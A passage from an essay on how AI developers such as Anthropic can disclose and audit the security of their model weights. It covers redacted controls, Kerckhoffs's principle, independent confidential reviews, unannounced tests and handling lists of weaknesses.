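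But redaction can make a security claim almost impossible to assess. In February, Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including egress limits and two-party approval, and blacked out part of a note on two-party approval. In August it again listed ten, with redacted caveats on six, but didn't say which six. A reader who relies on any two of the controls can't tell whether either works fully. If the caveats fell at random, the chance that both controls are free of them would be 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%. An outside reader also can't tell whether the redactions hide details that only an attacker would want or the fact that a control covers only half the company.

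Cryptographers have a rule, which Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a developer should be able to publish the design of its controls and keep only the keys and current faults secret. It could also publish how many people can reach the weights, the date and result of the last staged theft, and the number of exceptions in force. These figures might embarrass the developer, but that is a poor reason to withhold them. A foreign intelligence service would gain little from them, since it can already find likely targets on professional networking sites.

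For the rest, the usual answer is a confidential audit, in which an outsider sees everything and publishes a judgement without the details. Anthropic has written a fairly demanding procedure for its risk reports. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review must have no close personal ties to its staff. They get the report with only the redactions required by law, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must also say whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, and whether the hidden passages bear on any disagreement they have with the company. This last requirement would address the six unexplained caveats.

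Anthropic is required to use the procedure only when one of its models has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders and trustees decide whether both conditions apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for a review at any time and must approve the choice of reviewer. A board member or trustee worried about insiders can therefore ask for a review of the section on weight security now, without waiting for a law.

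The reviewer needs permission to run at least some of the six tests, because reviewing a report doesn't test the controls, and should choose which ones without telling the security team in advance. Payment is another weak point, because a firm that depends on audit fees from a handful of AI companies has a strong reason not to anger them. A regulator could assign the auditor from an approved list and have the developer pay into a common fund.

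The auditor also becomes an insider, whose notes list every weakness in one place. Sharing the full report with employees creates a similar risk. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees so that somebody can object if the public version misleads. This is a check on the company, but it also gives a list of weaknesses to the group a thief would most likely come from. The specific faults could go in an annex that only the auditor, a few trustees and the people repairing them may read. The auditor should read it on the developer's premises and leave the notes there. The developer has much less reason to hide a fault after repairing it, and could publish the details after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, as software companies commonly do with their own security flaws.
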